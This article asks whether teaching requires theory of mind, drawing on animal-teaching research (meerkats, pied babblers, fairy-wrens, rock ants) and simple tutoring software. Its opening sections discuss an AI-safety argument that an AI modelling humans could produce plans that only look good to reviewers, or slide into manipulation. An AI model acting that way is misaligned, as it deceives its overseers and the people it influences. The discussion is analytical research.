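# Teaching without theory of mind in animals and simple tutoring systems

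## What is being judged: teaching, theory of mind and the claim about manipulation

A domestic cat with kittens carries her prey back to them instead of killing and eating it on the spot, as a cat without kittens would. She brings it dead, disabled or unharmed, depending on the kittens' age. Kittens that practise on this prey learn to hunt earlier in life.

The cat does not need any idea of what her kittens know to do this. *Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to represent what another individual knows, believes or wants, and to use this to predict or influence that individual. The traditional account holds that teaching requires theory of mind, because a teacher who cannot tell that a pupil is ignorant has no reason to teach. Biologists have since described ants, birds and mammals that help others learn, apparently without it. Simple tutoring software also works without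 it, which we can confirm by reading the code instead of inferring it from behaviour.

Zoologists and developmental psychologists have long asked whether such cases count as teaching. The answer now also bears on an argument about the design of safe AI. This argument, here called the inseparability claim, holds that teaching and manipulation draw on the same capacity to model minds, so no system can be capable of teaching without also being capable of manipulation. *Manipulation* here means influence that works by misleading the target or exploiting its responses, and that serves the influencer at the target's expense or without regard to the target's interests.

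### Where the claim comes from

The idea that modelling people is dangerously close to manipulating them comes from Kumar and Garrabrant (2019). *Thoughts on Human Models* discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full breadth of human ability, and urges safety researchers to put more effort into designs that work without "human models". The term broadly covers models of what people want, how they think and how they behave, even a program that only predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome.

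One of their worries is about checking an AI's work. Suppose the system designs a city's transit network and people review the plans before construction. If the system knows a lot about transit and very little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people tend to approve of, it may have produced a design that only looks good, so the reviewers' approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

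They also worry about bugs. Engineers often build something slightly different from what they intended, so designs close to the intended one should also be safe. But "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", they write. A good psychological model of people lets a system predict their mistakes, the loopholes they will overlook and their reactions to what it does. A helpful system and a manipulative one could both use that knowledge, and a fairly small error might turn the first into the second.

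Kumar and Garrabrant do not discuss teaching, except to borrow "teaching to the test" as an analogy. To get from their essay to the inseparability claim, one has to add the premise that teaching a person requires modeling their mind. One also has to strengthen the conclusion from "very close", which allows that a careful engineer could keep the two apart, to "no system can have the first without the second", which rules that out.

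Still, the extension is natural, and it matters. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system that does not model people is hard to put to good use. Tutoring is an obvious good use, and anyone who follows their advice can keep at least some of it unless it requires a model of the pupil's mind.

### Three readings, and what would refute each

The strongest reading is that *all* teaching needs a model of minds. A single counterexample would refute it, and an ant would be one if it really teaches and has no model of its pupil's mind.

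A more modest reading restricts the claim to *flexible* teaching, the kind that carries over from one subject to another and copes with very different learners. The ant only leads nest-mates to a place, so a defender of this reading can accept all of the ant research. A counterexample would have to teach flexibly without a model of the learner's mind. One would still be enough, but it would be much harder to find, and because flexibility comes in degrees, people could dispute whether the candidate was flexible enough.

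On the mind-modeller reading, which runs in the opposite direction, anyone who models minds well enough to teach can also manipulate. This is the closest of the three readings to what Kumar and Garrabrant wrote. Evidence from ants and cats cannot refute it, because it applies only to those who model minds. A counterexample would be a system that models its pupils' minds well enough to teach them but cannot manipulate them.

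The inseparability claim depends on both the all-teaching reading, that every teacher models minds, and the mind-modeller reading, that anything that models minds can manipulate. Together they imply that every teacher can manipulate. A teacher without theory of mind disproves the first premise, but the conclusion could still be true, because an animal or a program might exploit others by following rules, just as it teaches by following rules. Whether that happens has to be examined separately.

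A good deal therefore depends on whether the proposed counterexamples are in fact teaching, and whether the animals or tutoring systems involved have more of a model of the learner than they appear to.

### What counts as teaching

*Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (Caro and Hauser, 1992) gives the definition of teaching that most biologists use, which has three criteria. First, the animal changes its behaviour only when a naive observer is present. Second, the change leaves the animal worse off, or at least brings it no immediate benefit. Third, as a result, the observer acquires knowledge or a skill earlier or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or one it would never have learned at all. The definition deliberately leaves out what the teacher thinks or intends, so that a field biologist can check each criterion by watching, timing and experimenting.

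A male songbird singing on his territory does not meet the definition of teaching, although young males learn their songs by listening to adults like him. He sings whether or not a young bird is in earshot, and he benefits immediately because his song keeps rivals away and attracts females. In most species the listener is not his son, since young birds typically start learning songs after they have left home, from neighbours with whom they will later compete for territory.

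A cheetah mother is a much stronger case. She brings her catch back alive for the cubs to chase and kill. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Educating Cheetah*, she starts with something easy, such as a newborn gazelle. She does this only when she has cubs, she eats later because of it, and she may lose the meal. But proof that the cubs hunt better as a result was missing. It is hard to get because cubs improve with age whatever their mother does, so researchers would need to compare them with cubs that had gone without the practice. *Lessons from animal teaching* (Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues, 2008) scored the evidence species by species. For cheetahs, it rated the evidence strong for the change in behaviour and for the cost, but called the learning "not proven but likely". For this reason Caro, who studied cheetahs, would not count them as teachers, though he told the National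 Wildlife Federation's *Do Animals Teach?* that the mothers "show many of the hallmarks of being good teachers".

The evidence for domestic cats has the opposite gap. Laboratory experiments showed that kittens become more skilled by practising on caught prey, but nobody had shown that the mother loses anything by providing it, although this is plausible. These two were the only compelling examples that Caro and Hauser had in 1992, and neither clearly met their definition by itself. The first animal shown to meet every criterion was a rock ant, in 2006.

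Most of the definition's problems concern the cost criterion. Parents who feed their young meet it, and the young come to like the food their parents bring, but the purpose of feeding is to feed. Hoppitt and colleagues therefore want extra evidence in such cases that natural selection has shaped the behaviour to promote learning. The criterion also excludes any teacher that benefits immediately. Byrne and Rapaport argued in 2011 that the whole definition was too restrictive, missed teaching that corrects the failings of individual slow learners, and was holding back the study of how human teaching works. Thornton and McAuliffe replied in *Teaching can teach us a lot* (2012) that the criteria apply to individuals as well as to populations, and that researchers should ask both whether teaching occurs and, if it does, how the animal achieves it.

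Caro and Hauser wrote their criteria for animals, so they need slight adjustment for software. A tutoring program runs only when a pupil uses it and has nothing to gain or lose by teaching, so it meets two of the criteria almost automatically. Whether it counts as teaching therefore depends almost entirely on whether pupils learn more with the program than they would have without it.

### The definition that requires an intention

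Many psychologists would say that none of the animals mentioned so far teach. On their *mentalistic* definition, someone teaches only if they act intending to help another learn. Strauss and Ziv hold that true teaching depends on theory of mind. The teacher has to understand that the learner knows less or has a misconception. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) treats their work as the most forceful case for the mentalistic view. The psychologist David Premack also thought the animal cases fundamentally different from human teaching, which in his view relies on theory of mind, language and an aesthetic motivation to teach.

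The mentalistic definition correctly allows for teaching that fails. A man who patiently explains long division to a child who takes in none of it has surely been teaching, but the functional definition excludes him because it requires that somebody learn.

The standard objection to explanations of teaching that rely on theory of mind is that they confuse what teaching does with how the teacher does it. Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*. They argue that the function of teaching is to promote learning, that theory of mind is one possible means, and that some animals are known to teach using simple rules of thumb. Caro and Hauser had similarly argued that natural selection could favour guided instruction in an animal that neither attributes mental states nor tracks its pupil's changing skill. In *How to learn about teaching*,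 the anthropologist Michelle Kline adds that only teaching behaviour has adaptive value, not the intention to teach by itself.

The choice of definition matters for the inseparability claim. If teaching requires theory of mind by definition, the all-teaching reading is true whatever the ants do, but it has no practical consequence. The psychologist Gergely Csibra has suggested that the animal cases might instead go by names like "scaffolding" or "charitable information donation". If everyone agreed to that, a designer who wanted an AI to help children with fractions without modelling their minds would ask whether it could do scaffolding, and the evidence would be the same. People want a tutor to help the pupil learn, so the functional definition is the right one for judging the claim, even though it leaves out sincere attempts to teach that fail.

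The range of species that teach also counts against the idea that teaching requires a sophisticated mind. If it did, chimpanzees should be among the clearest examples, but Hoppitt and colleagues found strong candidates among ants, bees, birds and several carnivores, and none among chimpanzees. They explain this by treating teaching as a form of altruism, which should evolve where the benefits of helping relatives learn outweigh the disadvantages to the teacher. Brandl and colleagues describe later reports of teaching in chimpanzees as controversial. Even if those reports are right, the strong candidates still include insects.

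### Four grades of teacher

A counterexample can also fail because the teacher turns out to have a model of the learner. Since "model" can mean nearly anything, it helps to sort teachers by the information they act on. A teacher's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation it can detect, and a *cue* is something observable, such as a call, a touch or a right answer, that triggers a teaching action.

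| Grade | What the policy uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Nothing about the learner | A music teacher who plays the pieces through unaltered and leaves the pupils to pick them up |
| Cue-driven rule | A cue from the learner | Meerkats that disable scorpions, or leave them intact, according to the pups' begging calls; software that moves a pupil up after three right answers in a row |
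| Knowledge estimate | A number for each skill, revised after each answer | Software that keeps a running probability that this pupil has mastered adding fractions |
| Inference about mental states | What the learner knows, believes or wants | A teacher who sees that a pupil's errors all follow from one false belief, and goes after the belief |

The fixed sequence and the cue-driven rule are both *mind-blind*, meaning that they represent nothing about the learner's knowledge, beliefs or wants. A meerkat can respond to an old pup's call without taking it as a sign of skill or of anything else.

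These grades describe teaching policies, and an individual with a theory of mind can still teach by a mind-blind policy. The music teacher, a real case from an ethnography of Bali that Kline cites, presumably knew what his pupils could and could not play, but he did not use that knowledge in his lessons. Baby talk may be similar. Adults in many societies speak to infants in a way that suits the infants' needs, and Kline suggests that they may do so because of their own feelings about babies, or because they want to see a baby react, without theorising about the infant's mind. So showing that a teacher has a theory of mind does not settle whether the teaching uses it.

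It is disputed whether a tutoring program's estimate of a pupil's knowledge counts as theory of mind, and the dispute is not only about words. Under the definition given earlier, a stored probability that a pupil has mastered a skill looks like a representation of what another individual knows, and the program acts on it. But the representation is very limited, because it covers only the degree of mastery, not misconceptions, and includes nothing about what the pupil wants or thinks of the tutor.

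Brandl and colleagues distinguish tracking a novice's progress towards expert performance from *mindreading* (their word for theory of mind), which represents learners in terms of what they know as well as what they do. Tracking uses learning processes of a kind they find in a broad range of vertebrates and invertebrates. A tally of right answers is clearly a form of tracking. A knowledge estimate starts from the same right and wrong answers, but it can treat a wrong answer as a slip by a pupil who probably knows the material. Because this distinguishes knowing from doing, the estimate partly meets their criterion for mindreading.

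Someone worried about AI may judge the knowledge estimate differently again. It is clearly a human model under the broad definition in *Thoughts on Human Models*, because it models an aspect of human thinking or behaviour. Yet it is hard to see how the probability that a student has mastered fractions would help a system find loopholes that people overlook. It is safest to base the case against the all-teaching reading on the two mind-blind grades, so that the case does not depend on how the knowledge estimate is classified.

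### Which kinds of teaching call for what

Even clear cases of teaching differ, and Kline sorts them by the obstacle that keeps the pupil from learning. Teaching by *social tolerance* suits a pupil who is attentive and only needs to see someone else do the task. The teacher puts up with close and intrusive watching, as women in Fiji do when children stick their hands into the mixing bowls. *Opportunity provisioning* is for tasks that are too hard or too dangerous to try alone. The teacher supplies a chance to practise, as cats and cheetahs do. *Stimulus or local enhancement* directs the attention of a pupil who is not attending to the right thing. Hens, for instance, peck harder at good food when their chicks seem to be eating bad food. *Evaluative feedback* is for pupils who miss the consequences of their own behaviour. In Kline's example, Fijian adults scold toddlers for touching another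 person's head, which is taboo. *Direct active teaching* is for a pupil who lacks both the attention and the access. The teacher communicates the information itself, in words or by demonstration, like the Fijian father who talked his eight-year-old daughter through removing a turtle's intestine.

Kline found candidate animal examples of every type of teaching except direct active teaching. The only reports of that type were two anecdotes about chimpanzee mothers who may have been demonstrating how to crack nuts.

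Kline also considers how easily a selfish teacher could abuse each type of teaching. A kitten that practises on a mouse learns from the mouse's behaviour, which doesn't depend on who supplied it, and the same is broadly true of teaching by tolerance and by drawing attention. Feedback is riskier for the pupil because it works by changing what the pupil does. Direct active teaching is the riskiest, since the pupil may have to take on trust things it cannot check. So the one type that animals seem to lack is also the most open to manipulation. This fits the reasoning behind the inseparability claim fairly well, though her ranking is based on theoretical argument and not on data about how often pupils are deceived.

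Kline treats theory of mind as one way for a teacher to find out what a pupil needs, and often a dispensable one. If pupils' needs vary with age, for example, the teacher can rely on signs of age. Theorising about the pupil's mind may become necessary only when pupils differ greatly in what they know and nothing observable reliably indicates the difference, though she allows that it may also be necessary when the teacher's explicit aim is to change a concept the pupil holds. This is about the best available statement of the flexible-teaching reading, because she names the conditions under which a teaching policy that ignores the pupil's mind should fail.

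Evidence from children gives that reading some support. In the studies that Brandl and colleagues review, three-year-olds teach mostly by demonstration and short commands. When asked whether the other child has mastered the game, they tend to reason, "I know that he learnt it because I taught him!" Slightly older children judge by how well the other child played, and from five or six they are better at fitting the lesson to the learner. These changes accompany a growing understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. In *The influence of children’s theory of mind and sibling relationship quality*, a study of Chinese families with two children, children who scored higher on theory of mind gave a sibling more positive feedback and used more cognitive strategies on mathematical, spatial and language tasks.

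These correlations suggest that theory of mind helps human children teach adaptively, but five-year-olds also have more language and self-control than three-year-olds. The correlations don't show whether other abilities could serve the same purpose. Brandl and colleagues think that much of adaptive teaching already depends on spotting errors, tracking progress, switching approach when one isn't working and resisting the urge to take over. In their view, mindreading is one component among these, and its importance varies between societies.

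Lomas and colleagues start from two things a teacher may have or lack, flexibility and sensitivity to the pupil's needs, and ask what different cognitive mechanisms contribute to deciding whom to teach, what to teach and how. The mechanisms can differ between these decisions, even for a single teacher. A cat does not have to choose her pupils or the subject, because she teaches her own kittens to deal with prey. She varies only the state in which she delivers the prey, according to the kittens' age. With a tutoring program, the school chooses the pupils and the designers choose the syllabus in advance, so the program only has to pick the next exercise. Someone who sits down with a stranger and has to discover what would be worth teaching them, and then how to teach it, has had none of these decisions made in advance. Teaching without theory of mind should be most likely to fail in this case,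 if it fails at all.

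## Testing whether an animal responds to a cue or to a mind

An animal has no code to read, so researchers have to infer its policy from behaviour, and observation alone is usually not enough. Suppose an adult gives easy prey to clumsy young and difficult prey to skilled young. It may be judging their skill, but it could also be responding to their size, voice or age. In nature, all of these change together, so an adult that used any one of them would hand out much the same prey, and longer observation wouldn't show which one it used.

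In *Teaching in Wild Meerkats*, Thornton and McAuliffe (2006) avoided this problem by experimentally inducing the teachers to give the wrong lesson. They also checked each of Caro and Hauser's criteria, so their study is the best model.

### What meerkats do with a scorpion

Meerkats are small mongooses that live in groups of three to 40 in dry parts of southern Africa. One dominant pair produces over 80% of a group's pups, according to the University of Cambridge, and other members help raise them. Below, "helpers" means all older animals that feed pups, including the parents.

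A meerkat foraging for itself eats prey where it catches it. When the group has young pups, it carries prey to a begging pup, often after killing or disabling it. Meerkats often disable scorpions by removing the sting. Pups start to follow the foragers at about 30 days old and very rarely find mobile prey themselves, yet by three months they have to live on a diet that includes lizards, spiders and dangerous scorpions.

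Over 22 months, Thornton and McAuliffe recorded more than 2,000 feeds. Milius, who covered the study for *Science News*, reports that 65% of the prey given to the youngest pups was alive, against almost 90% for the oldest. Live prey here includes scorpions without their stings. In separate records of dead, disabled and intact scorpions, the dead share falls and the intact share rises as pups age from roughly 30 to 90 days. Helpers therefore give even the youngest pups mostly live prey, and change the mixture gradually as the pups grow.

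A helper can kill a scorpion with one bite in a fraction of a second, but if it delivers the scorpion alive, it stays to watch the pup and may have to chase the prey. When prey escapes, the helper catches it and brings it back about a quarter of the time, according to Science News Explores' *Feeding School for Meerkats*, so much of the escaped prey is probably lost. These losses of time and food are small but still satisfy the criterion. An adult may eat hundreds of small items in a day, and helpers that give away more live prey do not measurably lose weight or gain it more slowly. By contrast, a cheetah family whose cub loses a gazelle may not eat again for days.

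Helpers give live prey even to young pups that regularly lose it. This suggests that they aren't just saving themselves the effort of killing it. If they were, they should give live prey only to pups old enough to kill it themselves.

### Whether the practice works

Thornton and McAuliffe tested whether pups learn from handling live prey by feeding them in the helpers' place. For three days they gave some pups four live, stingless scorpions a day. Their siblings got dead scorpions or the same weight of hard-boiled egg. Then each pup faced a live scorpion.

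All the pups that had practised on live scorpions subdued the test scorpion, while two-thirds of the egg-fed pups let it escape. The practised pups also did better than pups fed dead scorpions for the three days. This second comparison is more informative because both groups knew what a scorpion looked and tasted like, but only the practised pups had dealt with one that moved.

Strictly, this shows only that practice helps, whoever supplies it. The field observations connect the result to teaching by showing that pups get hardly any such practice except from helpers. The test came straight after the training, so it measures a head start in hunting, which is what the definition requires, rather than a lasting difference. Caro told Milius that the experiments were "clever" and satisfied his criteria.

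### Making the teachers get it wrong

None of this explains how a helper decides what state to deliver the prey in. Thornton and McAuliffe took their clue from the fact that helpers often catch and prepare prey out of sight of the pups before carrying it to one. In those cases, the helper can't be looking at the pup when it decides. It might be remembering how the pup did last time, or listening to the pups' calls. A pup following a forager begs loudly for hours, and its calls change as it grows.

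The researchers therefore recorded begging calls and played them to foraging groups. Groups with young pups heard the calls of old pups, and vice versa. This changed only the sound, while the pups' skill, size and history with their helpers stayed the same. The researchers looked at how much of the prey reached the pups alive.

| Pups in the group | Calls played | Expected if only skill matters | Expected if calls matter | Result |
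|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Old pups' | No change | More live prey | More live prey |
| Old | Young pups' | No change | More dead prey | More dead prey |

The first row is the striking one. Helpers brought live prey to pups that were too young to handle it. As long as calls and skill go together, "suit the prey to the pup's skill" and "suit the prey to the pup's call" produce the same behaviour, and every well-judged delivery is evidence for both. A misjudged delivery that follows the call is evidence for only one of them. The helpers' policy looks roughly like this:

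- If a helper catches prey and hears no begging, it eats the prey.
- If it hears young pups begging, it often kills or disables the prey, then takes it to a begging pup.
- If it hears old pups begging, it usually leaves the prey intact, then takes it to a begging pup.

Another playback experiment supports the idea that begging triggers the whole routine. In *Why do meerkat pups stop begging?*, researchers played begging calls to groups where begging had naturally ended, and the adults started bringing food again. The young were already feeding themselves, or were about to, so a helper that was considering their needs would have had little reason to resume.

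### What the playback leaves open

The playback rules out the idea that the pups' actual skill alone determines how helpers prepare prey. It also rules out a pure timetable, such as a hormonal change over the weeks after a birth, because the date of birth didn't change either.

The playback alone cannot distinguish a helper that follows a bare rule from one that makes a mistaken inference. A helper might hear an old pup, conclude that the pup is competent, and leave the scorpion intact for that reason. A piano teacher could make the same mistake if she heard a recording of an advanced student through the door and put out a Chopin étude, and then a beginner walked in. She would have a false belief about one pupil, but we would still say she has some idea of what her pupils know. Hoppitt and colleagues write that preparing prey does not depend on the helper's capacity to gauge the pup's skill.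 That is right in the sense that the helper doesn't need to assess the pup, but the playback doesn't rule out that it does.

The difference should appear in how the teacher responds to failure. The piano teacher would put the étude away after hearing two bars. To test meerkats the same way, researchers would keep playing the calls of older pups for days while the helpers watched young pups fail with live prey. Helpers that judge the pups' skill should go back to killing the prey, while helpers that only follow the calls should keep bringing it alive.

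The best evidence for something beyond the three-line rule is that helpers respond to some of a pup's failures. If a pup ignores the prey, the helper nudges the prey towards the pup. If the prey wanders off, the helper may fetch it, and sometimes disables it further before handing it back. Hoppitt and colleagues rightly take this as some sensitivity to how the pup performs. But each of these actions has a trigger the helper can see, so three more rules would cover them: nudge prey that the pup isn't touching, catch prey that is getting away, and bite again if the pup is struggling. Software that gives an easier question after a wrong answer is sensitive to performance in the same way.

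To have a learner model, the helper would also have to store something about a particular pup and use it later. For example, a helper that had to bite a scorpion twice for one pup would bring that pup its next scorpion already disabled, whatever the calls were like. Hoppitt and colleagues describe no such carry-over, but this is weak evidence against it, because in a large group an observer would have to follow particular pairs of helpers and pups closely to notice it.

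A later experiment gives some reason to favour the bare rule. Thornton and Malapert (2009) trained some meerkats to get food out of an apparatus and studied how the skill spread. If helpers understood in general that the young are ignorant and can learn, this was an opportunity to help. But the trained animals were more likely to block young observers than older ones from approaching. This is what we would expect if the teaching rule applies only to caught prey and begging pups, although an animal could also recognise ignorance and selfishly do nothing about it.

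Which account is right may not matter much for the all-teaching reading of the inseparability claim. The bare rule is enough to produce the change from dead to live prey that gives pups their practice, even if meerkats also think about what pups know.

### The same pup, different teachers

The three-line rule also leaves out differences between helpers. Thornton (2008), in *Variation in contributions to teaching by meerkats*, found that young helpers, which are still growing, give away live prey less often than older helpers and spend less time watching what the pup does with it. Helpers also watch for longer when the litter is small.

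Helpers are also more likely to kill large prey than small prey before handing it over, presumably because its escape would be a greater loss. They more often hand over *Parabuthus* scorpions intact, although these are more venomous, and more often kill *Opistophthalmus* scorpions, which are more aggressive and often pinch inexperienced meerkats.

Two equally inept pups can get different lessons because different helpers were nearby, or because one helper had found a bigger lizard. A fuller version of the policy would need the helper's condition and the type of prey as inputs, along with the call. A helper can detect all of these without knowing anything about the pup's mind.

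### Pied babblers: a call that comes with food

*Food-Offering Calls in Wild Golden Lion Tamarins* (2018) counted only four nonhuman species that satisfied Caro and Hauser's definition: meerkats, a species of ant, and two birds, the pied babbler and the superb fairy-wren. Both birds teach with sounds, and the best experiments on each concern the pupil.

Pied babblers live in groups in southern Africa, and like meerkats they share the work of raising young. In *Adult vocalizations during provisioning*, Raihani and Ridley describe how adults give a soft "purr" call when they feed nestlings, and how the young come to associate the call with food. After the young leave the nest, adults can use the call to bring them to a patch of food or lead them away from danger.

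Nestlings normally start begging in response to the purr call at about 13 days old. In an experiment published in 2008, Raihani and Ridley played extra purr calls to nestlings on days 9 to 11. Broods that heard the extra calls during feeding visits were responding by day 11, while those that heard them between visits did not start early. The nestlings therefore learned because the call came with food, not just because they heard it more often. This is ordinary Pavlovian conditioning.

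The disadvantage to the teacher is clearer than in meerkats, because adults that purr a lot gain less weight. Hoppitt and colleagues rated the evidence as strong on every criterion but wondered whether calling at the nest had some other function. Purring might get nestlings to open their mouths, which would speed up feeding and benefit the adult immediately. But adults begin to purr about a week before nestlings respond, so the call can't speed up feeding during that week. Adults might also be advertising their hard work to the rest of the group. If so, they should purr at a steady rate throughout, but they purr more as the nestlings get older.

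In the meerkat playback, Thornton and McAuliffe changed what the teachers heard and observed how they responded. Raihani and Ridley's babbler playback tested the pupils instead. It is excellent evidence that the nestlings learn, but it doesn't identify the cue that makes an adult purr. A rule such as "purr when feeding nestlings, and more as they get older" would account for the adults' behavior, and the week they spent purring at unresponsive nestlings shows that they don't need any sign of progress to continue. To find the cue, someone would have to swap nestlings of different ages between nests and see whether the adults adjusted their purring.

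### Fairy-wrens: lessons inside the egg

The female superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, calls to her eggs. Each call lasts a little over a second and contains a "signature" element that differs from one female to another. After hatching, her chicks beg with a call that closely resembles that element.

To test whether chicks inherit the call or learn it, Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues (2012) moved eggs between nests during incubation. The begging calls matched the signature of the foster mother that had incubated the eggs, so the chicks must have learned it, most likely before hatching. Colombelli-Négrel told All About Birds that it took nearly four years to convince other people (*Baby birds learn calls from their mothers while still in the egg*).

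The proposed benefit is protection from cuckoos, which lay their eggs in fairy-wren nests. A begging call that matches the mother's signature would work as a password. A cuckoo embryo in the same nest hears the same calls, but the University of Pennsylvania's *Forging a New Link* reports the researchers' explanation that it has less time to learn them. The mother starts calling on about the tenth day of incubation, which gives her own embryos five days to learn and a cuckoo only two.

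The evidence involving cuckoos is the weakest part of the story. The study included very few of them, and National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* reports earlier work which found that fairy-wrens abandon only 40% of nests containing a cuckoo. But the evidence that chicks learn the call doesn't depend on cuckoos. In the related red-backed fairy-wren, parents give more food to chicks whose begging more closely matches the call, so an accurate copy can be useful even without a cuckoo in the nest.

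*Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures* (Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) extended the finding with recordings of 125 females from eight species in the fairy-wren family. Females of all eight species called inside the nest, and their calls included a signature element that resembled their nestlings' begging calls. The researchers also played parts of the call to superb fairy-wren embryos and measured their heart rates. In one set of trials, 14 embryos heard only the call's introductory element and 13 heard only the signature. In another, 16 embryos each heard six different mixtures of the two. The signature produced the stronger response.

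They also found that mothers with slower calls had chicks with more accurate copies, which suggests something like baby talk. This is a correlation, and slow-calling mothers may differ in other ways. The heart-rate trials can't show whether slower calls cause more accurate copying because the tempo was the same throughout.

A more basic doubt is whether the mother is calling to the embryos at all. *Parent-embryo acoustic communication* notes that researchers have rarely asked whether such calls by parents are specifically signals to embryos. If a female calls on the nest for some other reason, the embryos may be overhearing her, as a young songbird overhears a territorial male. Kleindorfer and colleagues partly answer this doubt with recordings of females calling when no other bird is visible within ten metres, which suggests they aren't calling to a mate. The calls also begin at about the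 age when embryos first show signs of telling sounds apart.

If superb fairy-wrens teach their embryos by calling to them, it is hard to see how a model of the pupil could guide the mother. An embryo gives her no obvious sign of what it has learned. She can first hear the result when the chick hatches and begs, but she usually stops calling on the day of hatching. A rule based on days spent incubating would produce the same behavior. Researchers could test this by swapping a female's newly laid eggs for eggs that are about to hatch. If she still waited until her own tenth day of incubation to call, she would be timing her calls by how long she had been incubating.

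### A checklist for a new candidate

Plausible examples of animal teaching can turn out not to be teaching. Howard and Hoppitt, for instance, concluded in 2017 that ospreys do not teach their young how to kill prey at the nest. By 2008, only four of 60 studies of possible animal teaching had produced strong evidence that the pupils learned as a result.

1. *A comparison of the same adults with and without naive animals present.* Comparing parents with childless adults is not good enough, because parents tend to be older. Meerkats themselves provide a case that failed here. When they find fur or urine left by a predator, they react much as they would when mobbing a live one, although there is nothing to drive away. This could be a way to teach pups what danger smells like. Driscoll (2019), in *The function of the mobbing-like response to secondary predator cues*, presented fur and urine to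 groups with and without pups. A demonstration for pups should have been more intense when pups were there to see it, and the response was weaker.

2. *A measured cost, and a test of what else the adult might gain.* Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees*, timed chimpanzees before and after one gave another its termite-fishing probe. The donors then gathered fewer termites and the recipients gathered more, so the donors clearly paid for it. Among meerkats, by contrast, helpers sometimes let a pup take food straight from their mouths, and an early suggestion was that this teaches pups to accept new foods. But the young helpers that can least afford to teach do it disproportionately often, and there is no clear evidence that they save it for unfamiliar prey. It looks more like a cheap way to feed a pup.

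3. *A cue that the experimenter changes while the pupil stays the same.* This is the only item that bears directly on theory of mind, and an animal can qualify as a teacher without it. The experiment should put the suspected cue in conflict with the pupil's real ability, as the meerkat playback did. Ideally it should then continue for long enough to see whether the teacher corrects itself after watching the pupil fail.

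4. *A later test of the pupil against others that missed the lesson.* The chimpanzee recipients' extra termites, for example, are a gain in food and in opportunity to practise, and a gain in skill would need its own test. The controls should be the same age, preferably siblings, and should get the same amount of food. Withholding lessons from wild animals is rarely ethical or practical. Giving some of them extra lessons, or earlier ones, makes the same comparison possible, and it worked for both the meerkats and the babblers.

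## Reducing a lesson to a rule that a machine can run: tandem running in ants

The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* is two to three millimetres long and lives in colonies of around a hundred workers. When a worker finds food or a promising new nest, she goes home and leads one nest-mate back to it, slowly and with many stops. Biologists call this *tandem running*. It met all of Caro and Hauser's criteria in 2006, and the leader's part is so simple that researchers have tried replacing her with a pin.

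### What the two ants do

The leader gives off a scent that carries only a short way and attracts a single follower. As they walk, the follower taps the leader's hind legs and abdomen with her antennae. The leader's policy is roughly this:

- While the taps keep coming, walk towards the goal.
- If they stop, stand still.
- If they start again, walk on.
- If they don't start again after a long enough wait, give up.

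The follower has the more complicated job because she does the learning and decides when to stop for it, while the leader only has to know the way and wait. The follower often breaks off and walks in a loop, probably to look at landmarks, then comes back and taps the leader. According to the University of Bristol's press release *Nature paper* (2006), the leader slows down and the follower speeds up when the gap between them gets too large, and they do the opposite when it gets too small.

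Franks and Richardson (2006), in *Teaching in tandem-running ants*, argued that tandem running is teaching. Leading a follower slows the leader, who would reach the food about four times faster alone. Followers found the food in 201 seconds on average, compared with 310 seconds for ants without a guide, according to Live Science's *Ant School*.

A leader can also pick up a nest-mate and carry her to the food. Carrying is three times faster than a tandem run, but the passenger rides upside down and backwards and doesn't learn the way. The option of carrying makes the cost criterion more convincing here than in most species. Leaders should carry if all that matters is getting another worker to the food. Leading is worth the extra time if the follower's learning is valuable, which it probably is, since followers often go on to lead others.

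### What the leader can know about her pupil

Richardson told the University of Bristol that if an experimenter removes the follower and taps the leader with a hair at least twice a second, the leader continues. As in the meerkat playback, the teacher responds to a false cue, but here the pupil is no longer on the route.

The leader might still, in principle, infer from the taps that she has a pupil who is ready to move. But she seems to have little to go on except touch and scent, whereas a meerkat helper can see and hear the pup. In *Blinkered teaching* (2010), Franklin, Richardson and colleagues painted over one or both eyes of many of the ants in six colonies, then made the colonies move to a new nest. Ten followers had paint on both eyes, compared with about six expected by chance, so an ant doesn't need to see her leader. Only two leaders had paint on both eyes, and neither leader's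 eyes were completely covered. Runs went most smoothly at about 3 millimetres per second, whichever ant was painted. Franklin and colleagues concluded that the pair stay together by touch and scent, and use their eyes to find the way.

Franklin and colleagues found that pairs in which both ants could see were the slowest, which fits the usual explanation that the follower slows the pair by stopping to look at landmarks. But pairs with a sighted follower and a blinkered leader were among the fastest, even though that follower could also stop to look. They suggest that when both ants can see, both take time over the landmarks. If so, some of the delay benefits the leader, and the fourfold slowing overstates what she gives up for her pupil.

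Leaders also probably don't check whether a follower needs the lesson. In *Follower ants in a tandem pair are not always naïve*, Schultheiss, Raderschall and Narendra (2015) tracked 26 pairs of Australian sugar ants walking to the colony's feeding trees, about 20 metres from the nest. They removed the leader around halfway, except in two runs that broke up on their own. After a short search, 11 of the followers went on to the trees, so they evidently knew the way already. Another 11 searched for much longer and reached neither the trees nor the nest. Schultheiss and colleagues think the experienced followers were on their way to learn about a new feeding spot on a familiar tree. Even so, the pair crossed the familiar ground at about half the speed of a lone ant. A leader that kept track of what her follower knew could have saved them both that time. Sugar ants are only distantly related to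 rock ants, whose followers are more often novices, at least when the colony is moving to a new nest.

When rock ants move to a new nest, they lead one another there until enough ants have gathered, and then they switch to carrying their nest-mates. The switch depends on the number of ants at the new site. The ants still at home know no more about the route than they did before the switch, so here too, what an ant knows doesn't determine whether it gets a lesson.

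Franks nevertheless thinks that the exchange between the two ants is what makes this true teaching. He proposed adding to Caro and Hauser's criteria that the teacher must adjust the lesson to the pupil's pace, and that the pupil must signal when she has learned part of it and is ready for more. This requirement seems too strict, since it would rule out any lecture, as well as a fairy-wren calling to her eggs. Critics pointed out at the time that a teacher who ignores feedback may teach less well but can still teach.

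The proposal does identify something useful, though. Judging whether a pupil has understood seems to be the part of teaching that most needs theory of mind, and the leader of a tandem run never has to do it. The follower comes back when she has finished looking, just as a pupil presses a "next page" button when ready to continue.

### How long to wait for a lost pupil

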